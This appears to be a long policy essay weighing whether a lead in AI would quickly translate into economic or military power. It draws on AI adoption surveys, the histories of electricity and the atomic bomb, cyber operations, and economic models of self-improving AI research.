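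The share of firms using AI understates the share of people who work at such firms, because most firms are small and small firms use AI less. Weighting firms by employment raised the same paper's winter figure from 18% to 32%. According to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), AI use among firms with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7% over the six surveys to early October. Among firms with fewer than ten employees, it was 21% to 23%.

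Small changes in wording have large effects on these numbers. Until November 2025 the survey asked about AI in "producing goods or services", which would exclude a chatbot that drafts a firm's job adverts. About 12% of the largest firms answered yes to that question in September 2025, and about 30% answered yes to the broader question that replaced it by February 2026, but much of that difference comes from the change in wording. A chart of the older figures also appeared to show large firms giving up on AI in the summer of 2025, but later results did not confirm the decline.

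The wording changed again in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The survey now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", noting that this was formerly called AI. In the first results, the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% and the share answering yes slipped to 24.2%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. No one has shown that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers, but figures from before and after the change can no longer safely be treated as one series. The new name may also mislead readers, because the survey covers uses such as chatbots in accounting departments, while in the race argument the word means AI far beyond any human.

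### From first use to intensive use

Workers report more AI use than firms do. Allen (2026) notes in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 41% of Americans surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for work, while only about 18% of firms reported using AI. Some of the gap arises because workers are concentrated in large firms, and some probably comes from employees using chatbots that their employers didn't provide.

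Several surveys have also tried to measure how deeply firms use AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at American, British, German and Australian firms. The payments company Ramp tracks spending by more than 85,000 American businesses, and Inc. Russia (2026) reported Ramp's October figures. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its small-business training programme, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The consultancy McKinsey surveyed organisations for its 2026 report, and Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026) includes the figures.

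| Source | Any use | A sign of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% of firms | Executives use AI for 1.5 hours a week on average |
| Inc. Russia, on Ramp | 56.8% of client firms pay for AI | The median firm spends $16.32 per employee a month |
| The Tribune, on Goldman Sachs | 86% of small businesses | 15% have fully integrated AI into core operations |
| Fullstory, on McKinsey | Nearly 90% of respondents | 44% say AI is scaling across the enterprise |

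These samples lean towards firms that like new technology. Ramp's clients already use digital finance tools, and Goldman's small-business owners had signed up for a course on running a better company. The proportions of firms with any use are therefore too high for the whole economy, as the Census figures confirm. The gap between the columns is more reliable because it appears in all four sources.

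Ramp's figures show how unevenly firms use AI. Among the 1% of firms that spend the most, the median firm pays $10,200 per employee a month, more than 600 times the overall median. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, estimates that about 1% of the firms account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's clients. Engineering departments account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a purpose. Spending is an imperfect measure of use, partly because falling prices let firms use more AI without spending more. The average price of processing text fell by 21% in a single month, but falling prices cannot explain such a large gap between firms.

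For now, AI looks rather like one of the leading sectors in the older theory, with rapid growth in software and not much elsewhere. Ding would answer that every general-purpose technology starts out useful for only a few tasks. Ramp also has some evidence that AI is spreading to other work, since customer support rose from 0.8% of AI spending in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. That is fast compared with electrification, but it is one business function among one company's clients. Customer support may also be the easiest function for AI to spread to, because answering customers' questions in text is close to what chatbots already do.

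### What adoption has yielded so far

Software is the best place to look for results, because developers have used AI longest and most intensively. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They combined each developer's public activity with data on when they started using AI tools. They compared each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately by the time of the study.

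The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests the next few lines as a person types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents complete tasks on their own. Autocomplete raised the number of *commits*, the bundles of changes that developers save, by about 40%, and all three together raised it by 180%. Developers with all three tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, but they worked on only 50% more projects and shipped 30% more releases, meaning finished versions ready for people to use.

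Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the two, which means that a large supply of one makes up very poorly for a shortage of the other. A simplified version with one stage shows the effect. Let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort that goes into checking and releasing it, and suppose, for illustration, that they matter equally:

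*Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)*

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If *X* and *H* both start at 1, output *Y* is also 1. Tripling the code raises output by about 24%. Unlimited code would raise output by only 26%, because people still have to check all the code. If people also became twice as productive at checking, tripling the code would multiply output by 2.3.

This is probably the strongest statistical evidence for the diffusion account, since it shows a large gain at one task shrinking before it reaches the customer, in the industry that knows AI best. It also bears on the race argument, because a laboratory that automates coding may still be held back by its experiments or its reviewers. Whether that happens has to be judged from evidence on AI research itself. But the estimate covers the tools that developers had between 2022 and 2026. The bottleneck is human review,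 and Demirer and colleagues say that how far it loosens depends partly on whether future AI writes code that needs less review or takes over later stages. The gain in releases was already larger with all three generations of tools than with autocomplete alone, which raised releases by only 10%.

The extra software has not attracted many more users. In the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown, even though three of the four saw a clear or moderate rise in the number of new apps. More of the new apps fail to reach a modest audience. These apps may be of poor quality, or people may need time to discover them, but the study does not show which. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit might lie. The study is observational and its subjects chose to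 adopt the tools, although the researchers matched users on past activity and found no difference in trends before adoption.

Results across the wider economy are smaller. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over three years. The executives surveyed forecast a 1.4% gain in productivity over the next three. In an October revision of the survey, covering nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries, 78% of firms used AI, but it had so far added only 0.2% to annual productivity growth, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026). In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents reported any positive effect on operating profit.

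Profit is a weak test of whether a technology works. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs with the same tool, competition may force them to pass the savings to customers, leaving profits unchanged. The executives' answers about productivity are harder to dismiss, though few managers measure productivity precisely enough to notice a gain of half a per cent.

### Whether AI is spreading faster than electricity

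Demirer and colleagues call the speed of progress and diffusion a distinguishing feature of generative AI. The evidence that it spreads quickly is strong for first use. 24 Chasa reports Gallup figures showing that the share of American employees who use AI at work rose from 21% in 2023 to 52% in May 2026. By comparison, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after the country's first central power station opened.

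However, one of those figures counts people who use AI at all, while the other measures how much of the work electricity did. A closer equivalent for AI would be its share of working time. The executives' 1.5 hours a week is under 4% of a 40-hour week. If their habits are typical, AI's share of working time is now about the same as electric motors' share of factory power in 1899. AI reached that share in less than four years if we count from ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. If we count from 2012, as Ding does, it took 14 years, which is only slightly faster than electricity.

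First use of AI spreads quickly because it runs on computers, phones and internet connections that people already have, whereas electricity had to wait for power stations, wires and motors. Cloud computing is a fairer comparison because it also needed no new building on the customer's premises. Businesses have been able to rent it since the mid-2000s. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026) reports that by 2025, 54.6% of firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used cloud computing and 20.3% used AI. Among large firms in these countries, 52.1% used AI.

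The rapid uptake of chatbots is only weak evidence against diffusion theory, which concerns intensive use. Comin and Mestieri's history suggests we should expect a quick arrival followed by large and lasting differences in how intensively people use the technology.

This defence could make the theory untestable, if fast uptake never counts against it and slow gains always count for it. Ding avoids this by predicting no huge effect on productivity before 2030. A surge in American productivity in 2027 or 2028 would be evidence against him. So would a continued fast rise in intensive use, of which the growth in customer support may be an early sign. The surge could also come without most firms changing, if the few that spend thousands of dollars per employee grew quickly and took business from the rest, which Ding's account would not have predicted.

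### Whether China or the United States is ahead

Ding argues that China suffers from a *diffusion deficit*, meaning it ranks much higher in producing new technology than in using it. Common measures of innovation, such as research spending, scientific papers and patents, make China look like a rising leader in AI. But according to Wei and Solingen, he points in the book to a persistent gap in software engineering, business use of technology and the country's general ability to absorb information technology. Chinese businesses, for example, use cloud computing at half the American rate. Ding concludes that the United States is "better positioned to develop the skill infrastructure suitable for AI", and made the same case in an interview with The Wire China.

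Other evidence from software and services supports his view. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimated that AI wrote about 30% of new code in the United States by the end of 2024, and between 12% and 24% in each of Germany, France, India, Russia and China. According to an interview about AI diffusion published by the bank UBS, Chinese companies are less willing to pay for AI subscriptions at scale, which gives Chinese laboratories less reason to invest.

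Each of these measures could exaggerate the American lead. The coding figures end in 2024, before Chinese laboratories released most of their stronger models. Chinese firms that refuse to pay for a subscription may be running a free model on their own computers, and would then be missing from both subscription and cloud figures.

The opposite view is that China is better at putting technology to work. Its government's AI Plus programme sets national targets for using AI throughout the economy, and China installs more industrial robots than any other country. Drezner mentions writers who see China's dominance in green technology as a sign of its coming economic rise. Anthropic treats faster Chinese adoption as a serious danger.

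AI Plus is weak evidence so far because its targets only state what officials want. Firms might respond to a target by announcing adoption, as in Ding's example of Chinese hospitals that announced they had integrated DeepSeek. The robot figures are much better evidence. Factories don't install robots for publicity, and fitting one in usually means rearranging the work around it, which is the intensive adoption that matters in Ding's theory. China is also an exception to the finding that countries rank similarly across technologies, since it is well ahead in robots and well behind in cloud computing.

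Which of these better predicts China's use of AI depends on where AI turns out to be most valuable. If most of the gains come through software and office work, as they have so far, cloud computing is the better predictor and the United States has the advantage. The race argument concerns a later stage, in which automated factories turn a superintelligence's designs into drones and interceptors. That stage requires robots, people who know how to run them, and parts suppliers. The United States could therefore have better models and more productive offices while China is better prepared to build what the models design.

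## What military history shows about turning a technical lead into power

Ding's historical cases concern productivity, so they do not test whether a lead in AI would quickly bring military power. Military history is more relevant, and it includes both slow and fast changes. Electricity took decades to change how armed forces fought, but within weeks the atomic bomb changed how governments behaved.

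### How electricity changed armed forces

Most research on military innovation covers particular weapons, such as the aircraft carrier, and one review of 60 cases did not mention electricity. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, tried to fill this gap by studying how armed forces used electricity up to the end of the First World War. They expected a general-purpose technology to take a long time to improve many parts of an army or navy and to make the factories that supply it more productive.

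Electricity found many military uses. Searchlights guarded harbours against night attacks, and electric firing let a single trigger fire a warship's guns together. Telegraphs and radios let commanders coordinate distant forces. Many people had expected something more dramatic. Magazines predicted destructive electric rays, and the inventor of the Gatling gun imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Bradley Fiske, an officer who helped lead the US Navy's electrification, made the opposite mistake, writing in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". A decade later, warships could hardly operate without it. This record is a reason to distrust confident forecasts that AI will or will not produce a decisive weapon.

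Ding and Dafoe date when armed forces first used several electrical devices and when they used them widely.

| Use | First in service | Widespread | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British fleet | 1900 | 1914 | 14 years |
| Radio in military aircraft | 1916 to 1918 | 1938, in Germany | About 20 years |
| Electric gun firing in the British fleet | Early 1870s | 1914, in half the battlefleet | About 40 years |

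The delays vary so much that "decades" is a poor forecast for any single use. Radio at sea took 14 years even though it needed new equipment on every ship. The US Navy also took about 15 years to adopt radio fully, partly because captains used to commanding their ships independently did not want orders from headquarters. A better radio would not have removed that objection and might have strengthened it.

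Electricity also increased what factories could make. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when war broke out in 1914, and by the end of the war its factories were building 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap and plentiful electricity, although government money and wartime urgency must have mattered a great deal too. The example supports the race argument a little, because it shows that a country with skilled workers and modern factories can switch them to making weapons within four years, although building up that industry beforehand was slower.

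Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces gain most from a new technology when they can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. Russia is their main evidence. In 1904 it became the first country to jam an enemy's radio in battle, but ten years later Germany defeated its army at Tannenberg and took about 100,000 prisoners. One of the two main Russian armies there had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could read Russian marching orders. The Russian military had paid for research, trained scientists and bought more electrical equipment than any other customer in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical company of its own, and the war cut off its foreign suppliers.

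Russia was also poorer than Britain, which could explain the whole difference. To check this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which have few uses outside war. Russia nearly kept pace with Britain in this area, with 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, some as good as any foreign model. This suggests that its weak electrical industry did particular harm. The check is imperfect because Russian submarines depended on German engines and the whole test compares only two countries.

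The submarine also complicates the use of this history against the race argument. The first modern submarine entered service in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet of them. A narrow military technology had become important in little more than a decade without a broad civilian industry behind it. Ding and Dafoe accept that AI will have some specialised military uses with few links to commerce. If the most dangerous uses turn out to be of this kind, the history of electricity will be a poor guide to how soon they will matter. But the submarine's rapid spread also meant that no country kept it to itself.

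Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI as a whole has a gestation period like electricity's, starting with the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, it could last until around the 2050s. They acknowledge that technologies may now spread faster. They do not consider AI that improves itself, so their date assumes that people will do most of the work of adapting AI to military use.

### Whether commercial technology narrows the gap

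Ding and Dafoe quote a 2018 article by Michael Horowitz, who later wrote *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* with Lauren Kahn. Horowitz wrote that if military algorithms closely resemble civilian ones, advances are likely to reach armed forces around the world more quickly. This could narrow the military gap between the United States and China, and between them and other countries. Drezner made a similar argument by contrasting general-purpose technologies with space programmes, which are expensive to start and depend on governments.

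Horowitz presented this levelling effect as one possibility. He added that the most important military uses might come only from military research, and that the cost of computing might exclude all but the wealthiest countries. Since then, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which makes his point about computing more important.

Ding and Dafoe argue that a military with access to a technology may still be unable to adopt it, a point Ding also makes about firms. A government could download a free AI model and still lack the engineers to fit it into its supply depots, repair shops and intelligence offices. Ding and Dafoe therefore expect countries with many ordinary AI engineers to keep their advantage.

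Both views could be right about different uses of AI. A small state might catch up in one task within months by attaching commercial image-recognition software to cheap drones. It could still fall far behind a country that used AI throughout its armed forces, just as Russia had excellent electric mines but too few telephones.

If Horowitz is right, a military lead in AI would not last. If Ding and Dafoe are right, the lead would build slowly but could last a long time, and it would go to the country with the deepest pool of engineers, which might not be the one with the best model. The second view allows for American dominance, but racing to build the first superintelligence would be a poor way to achieve it.

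### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the strongest historical case for a sudden advantage. In August 1945 the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with one bomb each, and Japan announced its surrender nine days after the first, though historians disagree about how much the Soviet entry into the war contributed. Making the bombs required enormous factories, but the United States did not have to spread nuclear technology through its economy. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence will give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons".

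The American nuclear monopoly lasted about four years. A historian at the Carnegie Council (2010) dated it from the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* counts from the first American test, three weeks before Hiroshima, and describes how the question of when other countries would get the bomb drove policy throughout the monopoly.

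The arsenal was small for most of that time. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on the monopoly, gives these figures for the end of the war and the years after.

| Year | American nuclear warheads |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

The United States had trouble delivering its early atomic bombs. Until mid-1948 it had only about 30 to 35 bombers that could carry a nuclear weapon, and they needed foreign bases to reach the Soviet Union. A team of 39 people took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack of 303 bombing runs. No crew hit its target, and the typical miss was about two miles, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to be effective.

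American planners did not think the atomic bomb would win a war by itself. They thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in about six months, and some estimates were as short as two. They planned to retreat, bomb Soviet industry with atomic weapons over a long campaign, and meanwhile raise an army to return to the continent. The plan was much like the strategy of the Second World War, with atomic bombing in place of conventional bombing.

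The American nuclear monopoly still seems to have made Stalin careful. He asked for an occupation zone in Japan in August 1945, and when President Truman refused, the Soviet military forbade its forces to send ships or planes toward the northern island of Hokkaido. Soviet troops left Iran in 1946 after American pressure, and Moscow dropped its demands on Turkey. During the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949, Soviet forces closed the land routes to the city's western sectors but left the air routes open and did not jam the radars that guided the airlift. Stalin eventually accepted defeat. In private, he told his scientists that Hiroshima had broken the balance of power.

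But the American nuclear monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading Berlin or loosen his hold on Eastern Europe, and it prompted him to order a crash programme to build his own bomb. It is unclear how much of his caution came from the bomb. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* credits it in part, but concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when making decisions about Berlin. The Soviet Union had also just lost millions of people in a war, which gave it other reasons to avoid a new one.

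Both sides can therefore cite this case. Supporters of the race argument can point out that a handful of weapons influenced the Soviet Union, the second-strongest power on earth, without the slow adoption that electricity needed. Followers of Ding can answer that the United States had the invention in 1945 but lacked the bombs, aircraft and trained crews to use it decisively, and that the Soviet Union caught up while the United States was acquiring them.

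The value of a technical lead depends on whether its owner can produce usable weapons before a rival catches up. The American nuclear stockpile grew thirteenfold between 1947 and 1949, so the monopoly ended just as it was becoming formidable. The United States was still ahead in June 1950, with nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft to deliver them, while the Soviet Union could strike America only by sending bombers on one-way missions or smuggling weapons into harbours. If the Soviet bomb programme had taken four years longer, the United States might have been able to threaten to destroy the Soviet Union with little fear of retaliation.

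A country that leads in weapons must also be willing to use them. Truman hoped for a time that countries would agree to put nuclear weapons under international control, and he kept the arsenal in civilian custody in peacetime. A less cautious president might have gained more power from the four-year American nuclear monopoly, though with terrible loss of life.

The comparison with AI has the same weakness as the comparison with Otto's engine, because Soviet physicists had a fixed target and the rivals of a state with self-improving AI might have a moving one. But theft could help a rival more today. A spy in the 1940s could steal designs but not the factories that made plutonium, whereas a spy who stole a trained model would have the finished product.

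### Hacking as a fast route to power

Cyber operations are the form of military power least slowed by adoption. A model that finds a flaw in a program can also write the code to exploit it, and the target has already installed the program.

British codebreaking in the First World War is a useful precedent for a fairly small group gaining military power by using a new technology well. The codebreakers read German messages, tracked German submarines and deciphered the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The telegram's publication helped bring America into the war. Ding and Dafoe call the codebreaking perhaps the most powerful demonstration of how electricity shaped the conflict. The group was small, but it could draw experts and equipment from Britain's strong electrical industry.

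The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, has reported rapid growth in the cyber tasks that AI can complete on its own. The surge in Firefox fixes after early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview suggests that these skills also work on real software. But success in a simulated network or on one browser is a long way from disabling the armed forces of a country that is defending itself.

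Firefox is also the best evidence that defenders can gain as quickly as attackers, since its developers had the model first. But attackers have an advantage once a flaw is found. If an attacker and a defender find the same flaw on the same morning, the attacker can use it that afternoon, while the defender has to write a repair, check that it breaks nothing and send it out. Every organisation running the program then has to install it. A power company that tests each update first might take weeks, and a hospital with old equipment might never install it.

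Diffusion theory gives some support to the race argument here. Slow adoption limits what the leader's own economy can gain from a better model, but a rival whose firms and ministries are slow to adopt new software would also have more unpatched computers, making it an easier target for a foreign AI.

The leader can't exploit this advantage freely. Much of the world uses the same browsers and operating systems, so when an American company fixes a flaw in its software, Chinese users can install the fix too. If the American government kept a flaw secret to use it in attacks, American firms would remain exposed to anyone else who found it.

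Hacking is also less useful than a bomb for threatening a rival. After Hiroshima, everybody knew what the United States could do. A government that reveals how it could shut down a rival's radar gives the rival a chance to fix the weakness, but if the government stays silent, the rival has no reason to back down. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already compromised its systems. The leader's advantage might then help it win a war but would not prevent one.

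Even then, the attacker would need forces ready to exploit the damage. If hackers blinded an enemy's air defences for a day, a country with a strong air force could do a great deal, but a country without one would gain little. A lead in cyber capability is therefore likely to be worth most to a state that is already a major military power.

### Whether superintelligence could skip the slow steps

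The fullest argument that a country could bypass adoption assumes that a superintelligence could do the inventing, building and fighting itself. Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) describes what one country might do if it alone had AGI. Like Aschenbrenner, they describe millions of artificial researchers and combat drones, and they list hypersonic missiles, directed-energy weapons and genetically targeted diseases among the possible results.

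Drones would take far more industry to produce than a disease would. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. For example, the United States knew how to build an atomic bomb in 1945 but had only 13 of them two years later.

Automated industry could shorten that delay, but someone would first have to build the automated factories with existing machines and workers. Ding and Dafoe found that this kind of broad industrial change was slow with electricity. A superintelligence could plan it far better than people planned electrification. It might also persuade a government to suspend planning rules and commandeer factories, as governments did in both world wars. We can't reliably estimate how much time this would save, but Britain's rapid growth in aircraft production shows that industry can expand within years where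 it is already strong.

Testing is harder to speed up. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) summarises James Fearon's reasons for doubting that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. An attacker who wanted to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in one blow could never rehearse against the real target. The defender could meanwhile use decoys, move its launchers at random, disconnect its computers from outside networks and prepare other ways of delivering a warhead. If LeMay had been unable to order a practice attack, he would not have discovered that his crews could not hit a target.

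Such a strike would be very hard to carry out. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker will miss two warheads on average and has only about a 13% chance of destroying all 200. The attacker's prospects improve if one method, such as disabling the launch orders, would stop every warhead at once. But if that method failed, all 200 warheads could still be launched.

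Fearon is more worried that AI could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. This is a problem for the race argument as well as for public safety. American bombs were scarce in 1947 because making them required huge factories, which also made them hard for others to copy. A weapon that needs few people and little equipment would give the leader power quickly, but rivals could probably make it soon afterwards.

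Lindsay (2025) makes the organisational objection in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. He argues that machines can observe a battlefield and strike targets, but people must still judge what a war is for and what risks are acceptable. He therefore expects automated warfare to depend even more on people. He also puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. Much of his case thus rests on denying that whoever leads the race would have anything like a superintelligence, and it will not persuade people who think otherwise. His point about judgement could still hold if he is wrong about AGI, but a handful of leaders might supply that judgement while machines did everything else.

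Governments' limited aims in a war may matter more. The United States had overwhelming technical superiority in Afghanistan and withdrew in 2021, when the Taliban returned to power. It could have used far more force, but it did not think the country mattered enough to justify it. Better AI would have lowered the cost of fighting there, but the United States still would not have known how to build a government that Afghans would support.

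Nuclear weapons set the clearest limit on how much power a technical lead can bring. Goldstein and Salib doubt that AGI could easily disable an arsenal such as America's, which is spread across missiles, bombers and submarines. The weapons themselves are not networked, and seawater limits how far a submarine's sound carries. They acknowledge that hackers might reach the systems that transmit launch orders. A government that feared this could let more officers order a launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. Such measures would help preserve deterrence but increase the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

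The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1948 and still kept the countries it had occupied. If nuclear deterrence survives, a nuclear-armed China would have much less to fear from American threats than the Soviet Union did then.

Deterrence would not protect everything a rival cares about. America's nuclear arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk nuclear war over another country's territory. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with a monopoly on AGI to win wars of this kind much more often. They think that if America lost the race, it could still defend its own territory but might be unable to stop China from expanding in the South China Sea. China would still need enough ships, missiles and drones to win there, so its advantage would depend partly on how quickly its factories could build what its AI had designed.

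## What mathematical models of self-improvement imply

The race argument's second premise is that self-improvement turns a lead of months into a very large gap. How far ahead a leader's designs would be by the time its factories could build them depends on whether this is true. Historical cases cannot test the premise, so economists have turned to equations they already used to study how research drives growth. The equations cannot prove that an intelligence explosion will happen, but they identify a few quantities that would determine whether one does, and researchers have begun to measure some of them.

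### The simplest feedback model

Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work an AI does on a given set of chips. Let *C* stand for all the research effort that anyone has put into that software so far, and suppose that

*A = C^r*

The exponent *r* measures the returns to research. If *r* is 1, doubling the total effort doubles the quality. If *r* is 0.7, doubling the total effort multiplies the quality by only about 1.6, because researchers have already found the easier improvements.

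While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as good then lets the same chips do twice as much research, so *C* grows at a speed proportional to *A*. The time each doubling of *A* takes can be derived in three steps.

1. To double *A*, total effort *C* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
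2. The AI also works twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling, because *A* is twice as high.
3. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the last.

The outcome depends on whether *r* is above or below 1. The last column of the table below assumes that the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good.

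| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | About 18 years |
| 1 | The same | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 25 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 13 months |

When *r* is above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, about 37 months at *r* = 1.2. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Hardly anyone expects software to become infinitely good, so the equation must stop describing reality before then, but it could hold for long enough to matter.

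Progress could still be fast with an *r* below 1, because automating research would itself sharply increase research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who used this kind of model in their paper for Forethought, expect that soon after AI can do the whole job, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Suppose that software now doubles in quality every eight months, that automation cuts this to one month, and that *r* is 0.7. The first doubling after automation takes one month, the second 1.35 months, the third 1.8 months and so on, until the eighth takes eight months, as doublings did before automation. The first seven take 20 months in total, instead of nearly five years. A rival that started level but automated six months later would be about eightfold behind when it did. The gap would then narrow, because the leader's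 doublings would be taking longer than the rival's.

### Estimates of the returns to research

If software quality and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of software quality divided by that of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. In logarithms these are growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, which give an *r* of 1.07.

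Tadepalli compares this with four earlier papers, by Eth and Davidson; Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*; Erdil and colleagues; and Ho and Whitfill.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, for Forethought | Several kinds of software | None | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
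| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the six rows are weaker evidence than they appear. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same earlier estimates. Most of the ranges also include values well below 1, and progress speeds up at 1.1 but slows down at 0.9.

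The answer also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts staff, but laboratories have been buying chips even faster than they have been hiring, and researchers with more chips can run more experiments. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. Tadepalli's figures would give an *r* of about 0.9 if staff and chips mattered equally, and about 0.8 if only chips mattered. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates probably came from bigger experiments, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could not keep making its experiments bigger.

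Tadepalli's main criticism of the standard model is that it treats many weak researchers as a substitute for a good one. Its equations imply, implausibly, that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is how much research an AI does per chip on tasks it can already handle, and *capability* is the share of research tasks it can handle at all. An explosion requires gains in both. If capability doesn't improve, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. Efficiency must also improve, because otherwise the same chips have to cover more and more tasks and the number of automated researchers never grows.

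The efficiency condition is that *r* exceeds 1. For capability, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a non-profit. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's *time horizon*. Each time this horizon doubles, AI can take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives a capability return of about 3.5, well above 1. The weak point is the step from test tasks to research, because METR's tasks have clear end points and a laboratory's longest projects often do not.

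Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range for each input. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability grew fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the chosen ranges. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs combined. Laboratories could measure that rate on their own models, but outsiders have to infer it from prices and from the few models whose details are public.

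### Whether computing power would hold the loop back

Tadepalli's calculation includes the chips that run automated researchers but leaves out the chips they would use to test their ideas. If research needs large experiments, a million extra researchers sharing the same chips might achieve little. Economists would then call researchers and computing power *complements*, like the code and human checking in Demirer and colleagues' study of GitHub developers. If a clever researcher can instead get the same result from fewer or smaller experiments, the two are *substitutes*.

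*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the condition for an explosion depends on whether researchers and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, the condition is the familiar one, that *r* exceeds 1. If they are complements, a fixed supply of chips limits research effort however many automated researchers there are. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited researchers could at most double the output. In the complements case, an explosion would be possible only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers could also have set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

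One study tried to estimate how easily AI companies can replace researchers with computing by looking at how OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, so a company that could easily swap one for the other should have shifted strongly toward chips. In the study's first model, a 1% rise in the price of researchers relative to computing led companies to use about 2.6% more computing per researcher, which makes the two strong substitutes.

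Their second model counts experiments instead of raw computing power and reaches the opposite result. As the best models grow, realistic tests of new ideas must grow too. Chips became cheaper, but the largest training runs grew so quickly that each experiment near the frontier still became more expensive. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

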